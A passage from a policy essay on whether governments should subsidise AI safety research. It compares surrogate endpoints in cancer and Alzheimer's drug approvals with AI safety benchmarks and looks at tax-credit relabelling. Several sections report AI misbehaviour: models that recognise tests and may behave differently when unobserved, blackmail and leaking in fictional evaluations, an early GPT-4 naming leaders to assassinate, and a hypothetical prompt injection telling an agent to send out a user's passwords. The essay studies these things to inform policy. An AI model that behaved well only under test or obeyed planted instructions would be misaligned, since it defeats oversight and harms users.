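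The control group is necessary because half of these patients would have survived two years without the drug. Fixing the endpoint in advance prevents the company from measuring twenty things and reporting only the one that came out well. With only 50 patients in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −9 to 29 points, and the company couldn't rule out that the drug shortens lives. The calculation assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, so that one patient's death doesn't make another's more likely.

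A funder can pay for a result like this without understanding how the drug works. It only has to agree with the company beforehand on the endpoint and how large the benefit must be.

### Cancer drugs approved on surrogate endpoints

Survival can take years to measure. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments, based on a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement used in place of the benefit patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer life. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug provides that benefit.

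Cancer drugs given accelerated approval often have no confirmed benefit to patients years later. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, which left more than five years for the confirmatory trials. In 20 cases (43 percent), the trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. In 19 they did not show either, and in the other seven the results were still missing. Companies or the FDA withdrew ten of the 46 uses. The FDA gave regular approval to 29, including nine with no demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation.

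*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* finds a similar pattern over a longer period. For accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022, 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant survival benefit.

These are poor results for a system that AI policy might copy. But researchers could obtain them because patients' deaths eventually show whether tumour shrinkage predicted longer survival. Researchers can also compare the drugs' benefits with their cost. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, received cancer drugs under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Only 45 percent got a drug that extends survival for their condition. The whole group gained about 76,000 years of life at an extra cost of $20.1 billion,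 or roughly $263,000 per year of life. Three approvals accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain.

Later trials correct a bad surrogate only if somebody runs them and the regulator acts on the results. Cliff told the American Association for Cancer Research that the FDA gives up much of its leverage once it grants regular approval (AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024)). Some evidence suggests that this safeguard is weakening. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 approvals for adult cancers. The share based on trials with survival as the primary endpoint fell from 40 percent between 2006 and 2010 to 18.7 percent between 2021 and 2025, while the share that relied on tumour response rose from 10 to 42.6 percent. Most of the recent approvals based on surrogates were regular ones, which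 do not carry the same requirement for a confirmatory trial.

### The aducanumab case

The best-known dispute over a surrogate concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen ran two large placebo-controlled trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with the same entry criteria. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted failure. Six months later it announced that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had done better than those on placebo.

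Heidebrink and Paulson (2024) report the results in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*. On an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms, patients in EMERGE got worse by 1.74 points on placebo and by 1.35 on the high dose. The difference of 0.39 points is smaller than the smallest step on the scale. There was no significant difference in ENGAGE. About 35 percent of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, though most had no symptoms from it.

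An outside committee advised the FDA against approval in November 2020. The FDA granted accelerated approval the following June on different grounds: the drug reduced amyloid on brain scans, and less amyloid would probably mean slower decline. Biogen's own trials gave reason to doubt the second claim, because the drug had cleared amyloid about as well in ENGAGE as in EMERGE but hadn't helped patients in ENGAGE. Another drug, gantenerumab, had also cleared amyloid in trials without helping patients.

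The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete a confirmatory trial of aducanumab. In April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies, and few people ever took the drug. Biogen then dropped it and ended the trial, for reasons the company described as "not related to any safety or efficacy concerns" (Biogen 2024), so the trial never established whether the drug helped patients.

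A similar drug, lecanemab, also won accelerated approval for clearing amyloid, but it then earned regular approval based on a large trial in which patients taking it declined by 0.45 points less than those on placebo. Alzforum's *Adieu to Aduhelm* points out that this is nearly the same difference as in EMERGE. Neurologists can still disagree about whether half a point matters to a patient, but they are disagreeing about a measured effect on symptoms, and a longer trial could show whether it grows.

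### Harms that are rare or have never happened

An AI developer cannot wait for the final outcome in the same way. The harms that most worry supporters of a subsidy, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, are very rare or have never happened. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that safety research works.

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a research programme cuts it to 0.1 percent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years rises from about 95 percent to 99.5 percent. A funder that sees five years without a catastrophe therefore learns almost nothing about whether the programme cut the risk tenfold or had no effect. To show with 95 percent confidence that the annual risk is below 1 percent, the funder would have to observe about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

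Having more users does not make up for a short period of observation. A million conversations with a model give a good estimate of how often it insults people, but they are not independent in the way that patients are, because every copy of the model shares the same hidden faults. There is also no control group, because a catastrophe could harm people whether or not they used the safer model.

Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are more informative. But the number of known incidents also depends on how hard developers look for them and how much they disclose. Paying developers for a low count would give them a reason to look less.

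Developers and researchers rely instead on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is used much like a surrogate endpoint, as a substitute for measuring harm prevented, but no later trial checks whether models with better scores cause less harm.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined prompts, and just two looked for unforeseen dangers. For 166 of the 210, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines.

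A pass rate also leaves out how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxic language. Requests involving hate or toxic language are also nearly three times as common, so the model would let through about seven of them in every 100,000 queries, compared with one about self-harm. This correction still doesn't account for how much damage each failure does.

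### Whether safety scores measure safety

A benchmark could also reward developers for something they were going to improve anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the safety scores of dozens of chat models with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores were strongly correlated with capabilities. A developer could therefore have raised its score, and collected a payment tied to it, by building a more powerful model. Ren and colleagues also warned that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

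That study is more than two years old and mostly predates tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was safe. The others put the model in the agent's place. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for a user.

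The audit's firmest result concerns R-Judge's scoring rule. The benchmark reports an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that labeled every record unsafe would catch all of them and be right 52.7 percent of the time, for an F1 score of (2 × 0.527)/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. This beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A developer paid by this score could therefore earn money with a model that can't tell them apart at all.

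The benchmarks also disagree about which models are safest. Eighteen models completed three of the tests, and each test had a different winner.

| Model | Recognising safe records as safe (R-Judge) | Resisting hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **0.97** | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | **0.94** | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | **0.89** |

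Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm and last at recognising safe records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can do well there partly because it is incompetent. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found a similar lack of agreement when they ran twelve models through four benchmarks. On their scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.10.

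These tests can all be valid even though they rank agents differently, because they measure different behaviour, just as blood pressure and lung capacity would rank patients differently. But if a funder rewarded "the safest agent", its choice of test would largely determine the winner.

Some of the audit's results are better for benchmarks than the safetywashing argument implies. Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on two general knowledge tests with their behaviour on other tests, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Models with higher knowledge scores tended to do better on ordinary customer service tasks (0.60) but were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour). When the researchers extended the comparison to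 40 models, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16. These results show that at least some safety tests measure something other than capability, but the evidence is too thin to say that more capable models behave worse.

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build benchmarks. Those who worked in industry said they did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions and relied instead on user logs, user feedback and attempts to break the system. One participant who worked on mental health said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Five interviews can't represent an industry, but they suggest that a government might pay for scores that companies don't use themselves.

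### Models that recognise tests

People in a drug trial know they are in one, and this may affect how they feel. The placebo group knows it too, so comparing the groups removes most of the effect. AI testers have no such comparison group. If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

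*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. The project came from LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it seemed to come from a test or from someone with a real need. Each transcript's score was the share of "test" answers it received. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

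The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested was the company's best at spotting tests. All three have since released newer models.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of everyday behaviour. The researchers asked the models directly, which may itself have prompted suspicion, and they did not study whether the models acted on it. Their examples of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's traffic. The results also depended heavily on the method. Models were more likely to classify a transcript as a test when certain other models had written the replies in it, and questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another.

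Smaller models are worse at telling tests from real requests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 downloadable models, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that people had achieved on a similar task. The models were partly responding to formatting, since tests often look like exam questions. When the researchers swapped the formatting of tests and real requests, the best score fell to 0.622 and some models did no better than chance.

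They also checked whether the framing of a request changed what models did. One model firmly refused 16.5 percent of requests presented as real, but only 10.7 percent of the same requests presented as hypothetical. In another experiment, 35 models complied with 18 percent of harmful requests on average. The figure fell to 13.2 percent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 percent when it said that the situation was real. The experiment shows that a safety score can change with the wording of the test, but not that models generally behave worse with real users, since compliance was at least as low when they were told the situation was real as when they were told about a grader.

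Reading a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" is becoming a less reliable way for auditors to catch the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Anthropic models. When the institute asked them after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent. Yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6.

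Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to print a particular symbol whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity with three kinds of interpretability tool. None worked reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. Other research they cite found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open models. The distortion may therefore be small for many models, but a funder cannot reliably check how large it is in the model it pays for.

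### Paying for one measurable task among several

Even an honest developer would respond to a payment by doing more of whatever raises the score. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this can defeat the purpose of the payment. Its usual example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test results. The school also wants the teacher to encourage curiosity, which the test does not measure. Stronger rewards for test results can draw the teacher's time away from curiosity, so the school may do better with a fixed salary, even if the test accurately measures what it covers.

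A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI safety. Let *x* be a developer's effort on real risk reduction and *y* its effort on tuning a model to the test. The score is

score = 0.2*x* + 0.8*y*

and the effort costs the developer *x*²/2 + *y*²/2, so each extra unit of either kind costs more than the last. A funder pays $10 million per point. One more unit of *x* adds 0.2 points and earns $2 million. The developer keeps adding units until the next one would cost more than that, which happens at *x* = 2. One more unit of *y* earns $8 million, so the developer stops at *y* = 8.

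The score is 0.4 + 6.4 = 6.8, and the funder pays $68 million. Only 0.4 of the 6.8 points, or about 6 percent, reflect real risk reduction. Paying more per point does not raise that share. At $20 million per point, the developer doubles both kinds of effort and the funder pays $272 million, but the share stays at 6 percent. Keeping the test questions secret would help by making tuning harder. If it doubled the cost of tuning, the developer would choose *y* = 4 and the share would rise to about 11 percent.

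In this version the payment is wasteful but still buys some safety. It can reduce safety if the same researchers do both kinds of work, because time spent on one is lost to the other. Suppose the cost is now (*x* + *y*)²/2, and the developer already gains $3 million from each unit of real risk reduction because its customers value it. Without a subsidy, it chooses *x* = 3 and does no tuning. With a payment of $10 million per point, a unit of real work brings in $5 million and a unit of tuning $8 million, so the developer moves everyone to tuning and *x* falls from 3 to 0. A payment of $4 million per point would have raised *x* to 3.8, because real work would still have brought in more than tuning.

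How serious this is for AI depends on the weights, which nobody knows. They would be reversed for a test that was hard to pass without real improvement. Drug companies face a mild version of the same temptation when the FDA accepts tumour shrinkage as evidence that a drug works, since they can look for drugs that shrink tumours whether or not patients live longer. A confirmatory trial limits how much they can gain from this.

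The argument gives some support to the push side of the AI proposals. A tax credit does not depend on test scores, so it does not reward a developer for tuning its models to a test. This strengthens Eyal and Arbel's case for starting with broad categories of spending. But the credit does not reward success either, so a funder would still need some measure of results a few years later to learn whether the money had made anyone safer.

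### Testing narrower properties

Supporters of paying for results can reply that a funder does not need to measure AI safety as a whole. Gavi paid for vaccines that met a written specification, not for better health in general, and a funder could likewise specify one property of an AI system that independent testers can check.

Resistance to a specified attack is one such property. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in web pages for an AI agent to send its user's passwords to a stranger. The funder could hire testers to write 3,000 new pages of this kind and keep them secret until the test. If none of the attacks worked, and the pages were a fair sample, the funder could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attacks would succeed. Testers can measure this frequency in an afternoon, unlike the chance of a catastrophe.

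The audit by Wang and colleagues found that, after controlling for general knowledge, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The correlation was 0.72, although with only 19 models the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests check whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation suggests that they measure a real and fairly specific trait, but it doesn't show that either one measures safety in general.

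The security of stored models is another good candidate. A funder could give a team of professional hackers three months and a fixed budget to copy a developer's most valuable model, without telling the developer's staff when the attempt would begin. Evaluation awareness matters much less here, because the exercise mainly tests the company's computers and employees. The result would also be fairly easy to interpret, since a successful copy would show that the security was not good enough.

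Narrow tests like these could greatly improve the weights in the earlier example. With a score of 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* and the original costs, a payment of $10 million per point would yield *x* = 8 and *y* = 2, and about 94 percent of the score would reflect real work. But *x* would stand for progress against a single danger. Real attackers will look for a method that the tester's list left out, rather than pick one from it at random. The tested property also has to matter. Stopping thieves from copying a model prevents some serious harms, but not those from a model that behaves dangerously while its own developer is using it. If the developer moved researchers from that problem to computer security to earn the payment, it could pass the test fairly and still leave the public less safe.

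## Which spending counts as safety research

A tax credit doesn't require measuring results, but the law has to define which spending qualifies. The orphan drug credit covers clinical trial costs, which are fairly easy to identify, whereas an AI developer could book many expenses as either safety research or product development.

### Why trial costs are easy to identify

Suppose a company tests a drug for a rare muscle disease on 120 patients. Before the trial starts, the company gives the FDA a protocol, a written plan that names the drug, the disease, the dose and the number of patients. The company usually also has to list the trial in a public register, with its start and completion dates, unless it is an early Phase I trial. Hospitals bill the company for the patients they treat, and a contractor bills it for managing the data. A tax inspector who doubts an invoice for 30 muscle biopsies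 can check whether the protocol called for them and whether they took place after the FDA designated the drug as a treatment for a rare disease.

Some costs are harder to assign. A statistician may work on five trials, so the company has to divide one salary among them. A cancer drug may be tested in a trial that includes patients with both rare and common tumours, but the credit covers only testing related to the rare disease. These disputes are mostly about how to split a cost. The company would find it much harder to claim that manufacturing tablets for sale is a clinical trial.

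The exclusion of laboratory work also helps, because at that stage a company may not yet know which disease a molecule will treat.

### Three expenses that could go either way

The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight fields of research but sets no rules for which wages, chips or contractors count. Some of the fields are very broad. As Haykel describes them, "human-AI collaboration" covers research on effective ways for people and AI to interact, which could include redesigning a chatbot so that customers use it more, and "AI governance" covers risk management practices, so a developer might include its lawyers' salaries. According to Narotzki, Eyal and Arbel's categories also include training staff in secure AI design. Many software companies would do some of that training anyway.

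Even the fields closest to the usual meaning of AI safety leave a lot of room for interpretation about which spending counts. For example, a developer might have three expenses and a credit worth 25 percent of whatever qualifies.

The developer spends $20 million on human feedback training. Contractors read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains its model to give more answers like those. In one pair out of ten, the answers respond to a dangerous request, such as one for help making a poison, and the contractors pick the refusal. In the rest, they mostly pick the clearer or more accurate answer. The developer could claim a tenth of the cost as safety research, or it could claim all of it on the grounds that the training brings the model closer to human values, which is how the proposal describes alignment.

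The developer spends another $4 million on a red-team exercise in which outside hackers try to make its new coding agent leak passwords. This fits the proposal's field of protection against attacks. But the developer plans to sell the agent to banks, which won't buy one that leaks passwords, so the exercise is also product testing. The general US research credit excludes routine testing for quality control, and a safety credit with the same rule might pay nothing for the exercise. The developer's engineers can also train the agent on records of its failures, which may make it harder to trick and better at its job.

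The developer's largest expense is a cluster of chips that costs $200 million a year. An interpretability team, which studies the model's internal workings, uses 5 percent of the computing time, and the developer trains new models with the rest. Measured by use, the safety share is $10 million. If the developer has reserved 20 percent of the cluster for the team but lends the idle part to other projects, it might claim $40 million. More aggressively, it could also claim some of the training costs, since interpretability researchers need a model to study.

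| Expense | Total cost | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback training | $20 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| Red-team exercise | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Shared cluster | $200 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| All three | $224 million | $12 million | $64 million |
| Credit at 25 percent | | $3 million | $16 million |

The developer does exactly the same work in both cases, but the broad claim earns it $13 million more.

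### Meta's data centres as experiments

A current dispute over the general research credit involves a similar question. The New York Times reported on 30 September 2026 that Meta claims the credit for equipment in its AI data centres. According to *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026), the company classifies the data centres as "pilot models" and claims chips from Nvidia and other suppliers as research supplies. Treasury regulations define a pilot model as a version of a product that a company builds to resolve uncertainty about it during development. Standard business operations do not qualify for the credit.

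Meta's research credits rose from $700 million in 2023 to $2 billion in 2024, when the company began using this approach, and to $3.9 billion in 2025. Those totals cover all of Meta's research, so they don't show how much came from data centres. On 13 October, seven Democratic senators asked Meta to reveal by the end of the month how much came from chips, computing equipment and other data centre materials (Gioino, 2026, *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*).

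Meta says the facilities require real experimentation. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Times that Meta had invested $200 billion in research and development over five years. He said that, like other companies of its size, Meta was using incentives Congress created to encourage such investment. The company declined to say what made the data centres experimental.

Tax specialists disagree about the claim. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Meta Saved Nearly $4 Billion In Taxes Last Year* that Meta consulted tax attorneys before going ahead and that its auditor, EY, signed off on the plan. Alex Sadler, a former Justice Department tax lawyer, told a tax conference that the use of pilot models was controversial, particularly when companies treat commercial production as research. Sadler asked whether the whole cost of a $10 billion data centre becomes a research expense because the centre does something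 new. Lisa De Simone, a former EY tax adviser, pointed out that Meta's own accountants have warned investors that the IRS might overturn the benefits. Meta has set aside $18.74 billion for all its disputed tax positions, and it lists uncertainty about its research credits as the biggest factor.

James Shannon, the former congressman who first sponsored the credit, said it was meant to encourage investment in people and knowledge. *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, from ITEP, a think tank that often criticises corporate tax breaks, likewise argues that the credit should support the search for answers nobody has yet, not whatever equipment a technology company needs.

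A data centre can be partly experimental, since engineers may not know whether a new cooling system or a very large network of chips will work. But that uncertainty may not make every chip in the building a research cost. A safety credit would raise the same problem whenever a developer ran a small safety experiment as part of a large training run. The IRS may yet accept Meta's claims, which would make them a lawful use of a loose definition. But after 45 years, specialists still disagree about whether the research credit covers one of the AI industry's largest expenses.

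### How much research Chinese firms relabelled

Relabelling is hard to measure because a company that does it successfully files a normal-looking tax return, but a Chinese tax break offered an unusual chance to detect it. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied InnoCom, a programme that after 2008 cut the corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for firms that qualified as high-tech. To qualify, large firms had to report research spending of at least 3 percent of sales, medium-sized firms 4 percent, and small firms 6 percent. Firms also had to meet conditions on their staff and products.

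Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, taxable profits of 100 million and research spending of 22 million, which is 8 million short of the threshold. If it reclassifies 8 million yuan of office and business travel costs as research and meets the other conditions, its tax bill falls from 25 million to 15 million, even though it has done no extra research.

Chen and colleagues examined tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms clustered at the research threshold for their own size but not at those for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates before the 2008 reform, and they began to cluster only after they lost that advantage. This is strong evidence that the tax break changed what firms reported.

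To find out how much of the change was real, the economists used the fact that Chinese accounting treats research as an administrative expense. At each threshold, firms' other administrative expenses suddenly dropped. For large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The economists found no sign that firms were manipulating their sales figures or moving other kinds of costs. Inventing an expense was also difficult, because the tax authority had records of invoices from the firms' business partners.

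The drop has other possible explanations. Some firms may have cut office costs to pay for research, or begun to record research they had missed. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm can do more research, relabel other spending or ignore the programme, and fitted it to the tax records. They estimate that relabelled spending made up 24.2 percent of reported research spending on average. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) used a different measure and attributed 30 percent of the *increase* in reported research to relabelling.

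So most of the reported research was real, and the programme may have been worthwhile despite the relabelling. The economists calculate that it breaks even for society if doubling average research spending raises firms' productivity by 6.9 percent through spillovers, and other studies often find larger effects. A safety subsidy could also be worthwhile despite some relabelling if the real research it bought was valuable enough.

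The Chinese figure can't be used as a forecast for AI. According to the study it comes from, relabelling is probably worse in developing economies, and a firm just below an InnoCom threshold could gain far more from a small change in its accounts than it would under an ordinary credit. But the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation also has a threshold, which is the previous year's spending. A developer that reported $40 million last year and plans to spend $39 million this year would get no credit. If it relabelled $1.1 million of product work, it would qualify on the full $40.1 million and earn about $10 million at the 25 percent rate. The next year it would have to exceed $40.1 million, so it would have a reason to relabel again.

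### Whether developers would bother to relabel

Arbel doubts that developers would risk their reputations to divert a modest safety subsidy into capabilities research, because their incentives to invest in capabilities are "already saturated."

This is plausible as a claim about research plans, since a company that spends billions of dollars on computing doesn't need $13 million from a safety credit to train its next model. But a developer can relabel its spending without diverting anything. The developer in the earlier example could collect the $13 million by changing only its tax return, without moving any engineers or chips. It may want a lower tax bill even if it already has all the capabilities funding it can use. Meta claimed the research credit even though it had ample reason to build AI data centres without it.

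Relabelling is also cheaper than doing new safety research. If a developer spends $1 million on new safety work, a 25 percent credit returns $250,000, so the work makes financial sense only if it is worth at least $750,000 to the company. If the developer relabels $1 million of existing spending, it gets the same $250,000, and its only added costs are tax advice and a possible penalty. The gain would be smaller if the spending already earned the general research credit and the developer couldn't claim both.

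The penalty may not be much of a deterrent. The usual US penalty for a substantial understatement of tax is 20 percent of the unpaid amount. If the IRS rejected the extra $13 million in credit, the developer would have to repay it plus a $2.6 million penalty, or $15.6 million in all. Leaving aside interest and fees, the broad claim would be profitable on average if the chance of rejection was below 83 percent (13 divided by 15.6). A developer with a reasonable legal argument might avoid the penalty.

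Reputation could matter more, since a developer that presents itself as careful would look bad if a newspaper showed that its safety budget was mostly product development. But tax returns are confidential, and Meta had been claiming the research credit for data centres for about two years before any outlet reported it. A developer could also reply, truthfully, that human feedback training makes models safer. Critics would then have to argue about how much of the spending was for safety, and that dispute is unlikely to cause much of a scandal.

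Arbel's reply is also hard to reconcile with his case for the credit. He expects the credit to influence a research director deciding where to send the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. A credit large enough to change that decision is probably large enough to interest the company's tax department, which can earn the same money without reassigning any engineers or chips.

### Documentation, audits and broad categories

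Supporters of a safety credit would rely on records and audits to limit relabelling. This should be easier for AI companies than for drug companies, because their computer systems can automatically record which job used which chips and for how long. An auditor could use these logs to reject the claim for 20 percent of the cluster in the earlier example. The logs would help much less with human feedback training, where one job serves both purposes. An auditor would know what ran and what it cost, but would still have to decide how much of it was safety research.

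A written plan would help if the developer had to file it before starting work, as a drug company does with its protocol. An auditor could then compare the planned question, staff and computing budget with what happened. This would work well for a separate interpretability project. For a large training run, though, the developer could accurately list safety as one of several aims, and the plan would not show how much of the spending was for safety.

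Haykel describes the plan's publication requirement as a straightforward way for outsiders to assess whether the incentive promotes meaningful research. The requirement would make it harder to claim the incentive for research that never took place. But readers can't tell from a published paper whether the work cost $1 million or $10 million, and the developer could redact sensitive parts.

The Chinese evidence on audits is mixed. Firms had to pass a special audit to enter InnoCom, and Chen and colleagues still found substantial relabelling. They note that a single audit may miss it because firms can easily reclassify administrative expenses as research. They also find that concentrating inspections on fewer firms makes relabelling more costly, whereas an ordinary credit spreads inspectors thinly across everyone who claims it. The IRS could examine every frontier developer closely each year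 because there are so few of them. This is probably the best argument that a safety credit would suffer less relabelling than research credits usually do.

The inspectors would still need enough expertise to question what they were told. Attestation bodies could supply that expertise, but they would need funding that didn't depend on developers' fees. EY, which approved Meta's plan, has since pitched the same approach to other companies, according to Dina. A firm that checks a claim can therefore also have a commercial interest in it, though that doesn't make EY's advice wrong. Eyal and Arbel's plan to take back tax benefits after a serious safety failure wouldn't solve this problem either, because a developer can overstate its safety spending for years without causing such a failure.

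The broad categories that Eyal and Arbel would start with are easier to administer because fewer claims fall near the edge. But this is partly because they also subsidize more product development, and false reporting falls only because claims that would be false under narrower categories now qualify. Congress could narrow the categories later, but no number as simple as the orphan drug credit's patient count separates the safety part of a training run from the rest. By then, developers would also be collecting money under the old rules and would have a reason to defend them.

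A credit with narrow categories would favour the spending that the IRS could most easily verify, such as payments to outside testers and the budgets of separate safety teams. A developer that made its models safer by changing how it trained them might receive nothing. It would then have a financial reason to move safety researchers from the teams that build the models into a separate department, even if they were more useful where they were.

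## Safety work that developers would do anyway

Even a developer that reports its spending honestly can collect a subsidy for work it would have done anyway. Economists call the share of subsidised work that depends on the subsidy "additionality". If a developer claims a credit on $10 million of safety research but would have spent $9 million without the credit, additionality is 10 percent.

An AI credit may pay developers for safety research that already benefits them enough to do anyway. The benefit alone is not a problem, since drug companies also own, and hope to profit from, the drugs that the government helps pay for. But a treatment for a disease with 5,000 patients may never earn back the cost of its trials, while much AI safety work is profitable because customers want models that follow instructions, keep secrets and don't make things up.

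If a neglected drug works, the public gets the benefit it paid for each time another patient takes it. Safety work, by contrast, can lead a developer to release a model sooner or sell it for more sensitive tasks, and the public may gain or lose from that.

### Safety training that improved the product

The best-documented example is human feedback training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, which had learned to continue text and often followed instructions poorly. Human judges preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

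The judges also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company could therefore use the technique to sell a better product that was more than 100 times smaller and cost less to run, so OpenAI needed no government subsidy to keep using it.

OpenAI used human feedback again for GPT-4. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that this made the model more useful, so customers would pay more for it and OpenAI would have more money to train the next one. The paper also describes a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When an outside tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI could hardly have sold the model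 in that state, so the later training for harmlessness had commercial value too, though part of its benefit went to people who would never use the model.

Research with no obvious commercial use can also prove useful to developers. One team found a way for models to handle longer texts and credited the idea partly to interpretability research. Guest and colleagues, who cite this example, doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much, since so many people already work on capabilities directly.

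They are more worried about what they call a dangerous valley, in which a model is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. In an invented example, a developer expects to earn $1 billion from releasing a model, and a serious accident would cost the developer $15 billion and other people $100 billion. If the chance of an accident is 10 percent, the developer's expected loss is $1.5 billion, so it holds the model back. Safety work that halves the chance to 5 percent cuts that loss to $750 million, so the developer releases the model. Other people then gain $2 billion from using it but face $5 billion of expected harm, so the safety work has left them worse off. They benefit overall only if the chance of an accident falls below 2 percent.

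The FDA exists partly to stop drug companies from making this kind of decision alone. Guest and colleagues want something similar for AI. They still think public support for alignment research would be very beneficial if governments dealt with such problems.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic has been the most open about the commercial value of safety. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, found "synergies" between safety research and building models for businesses. An executive at Salesforce, a software company, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude, Anthropic's model, was more secure than competing models.

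According to Kahn, many business customers found it harder to trick Claude into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. A bank has its own reasons to care about secrets and hate speech. It would suffer very little of the harm from a bioweapon, but it may end up paying for some protection against one, because the same defences can help block all three kinds of request.

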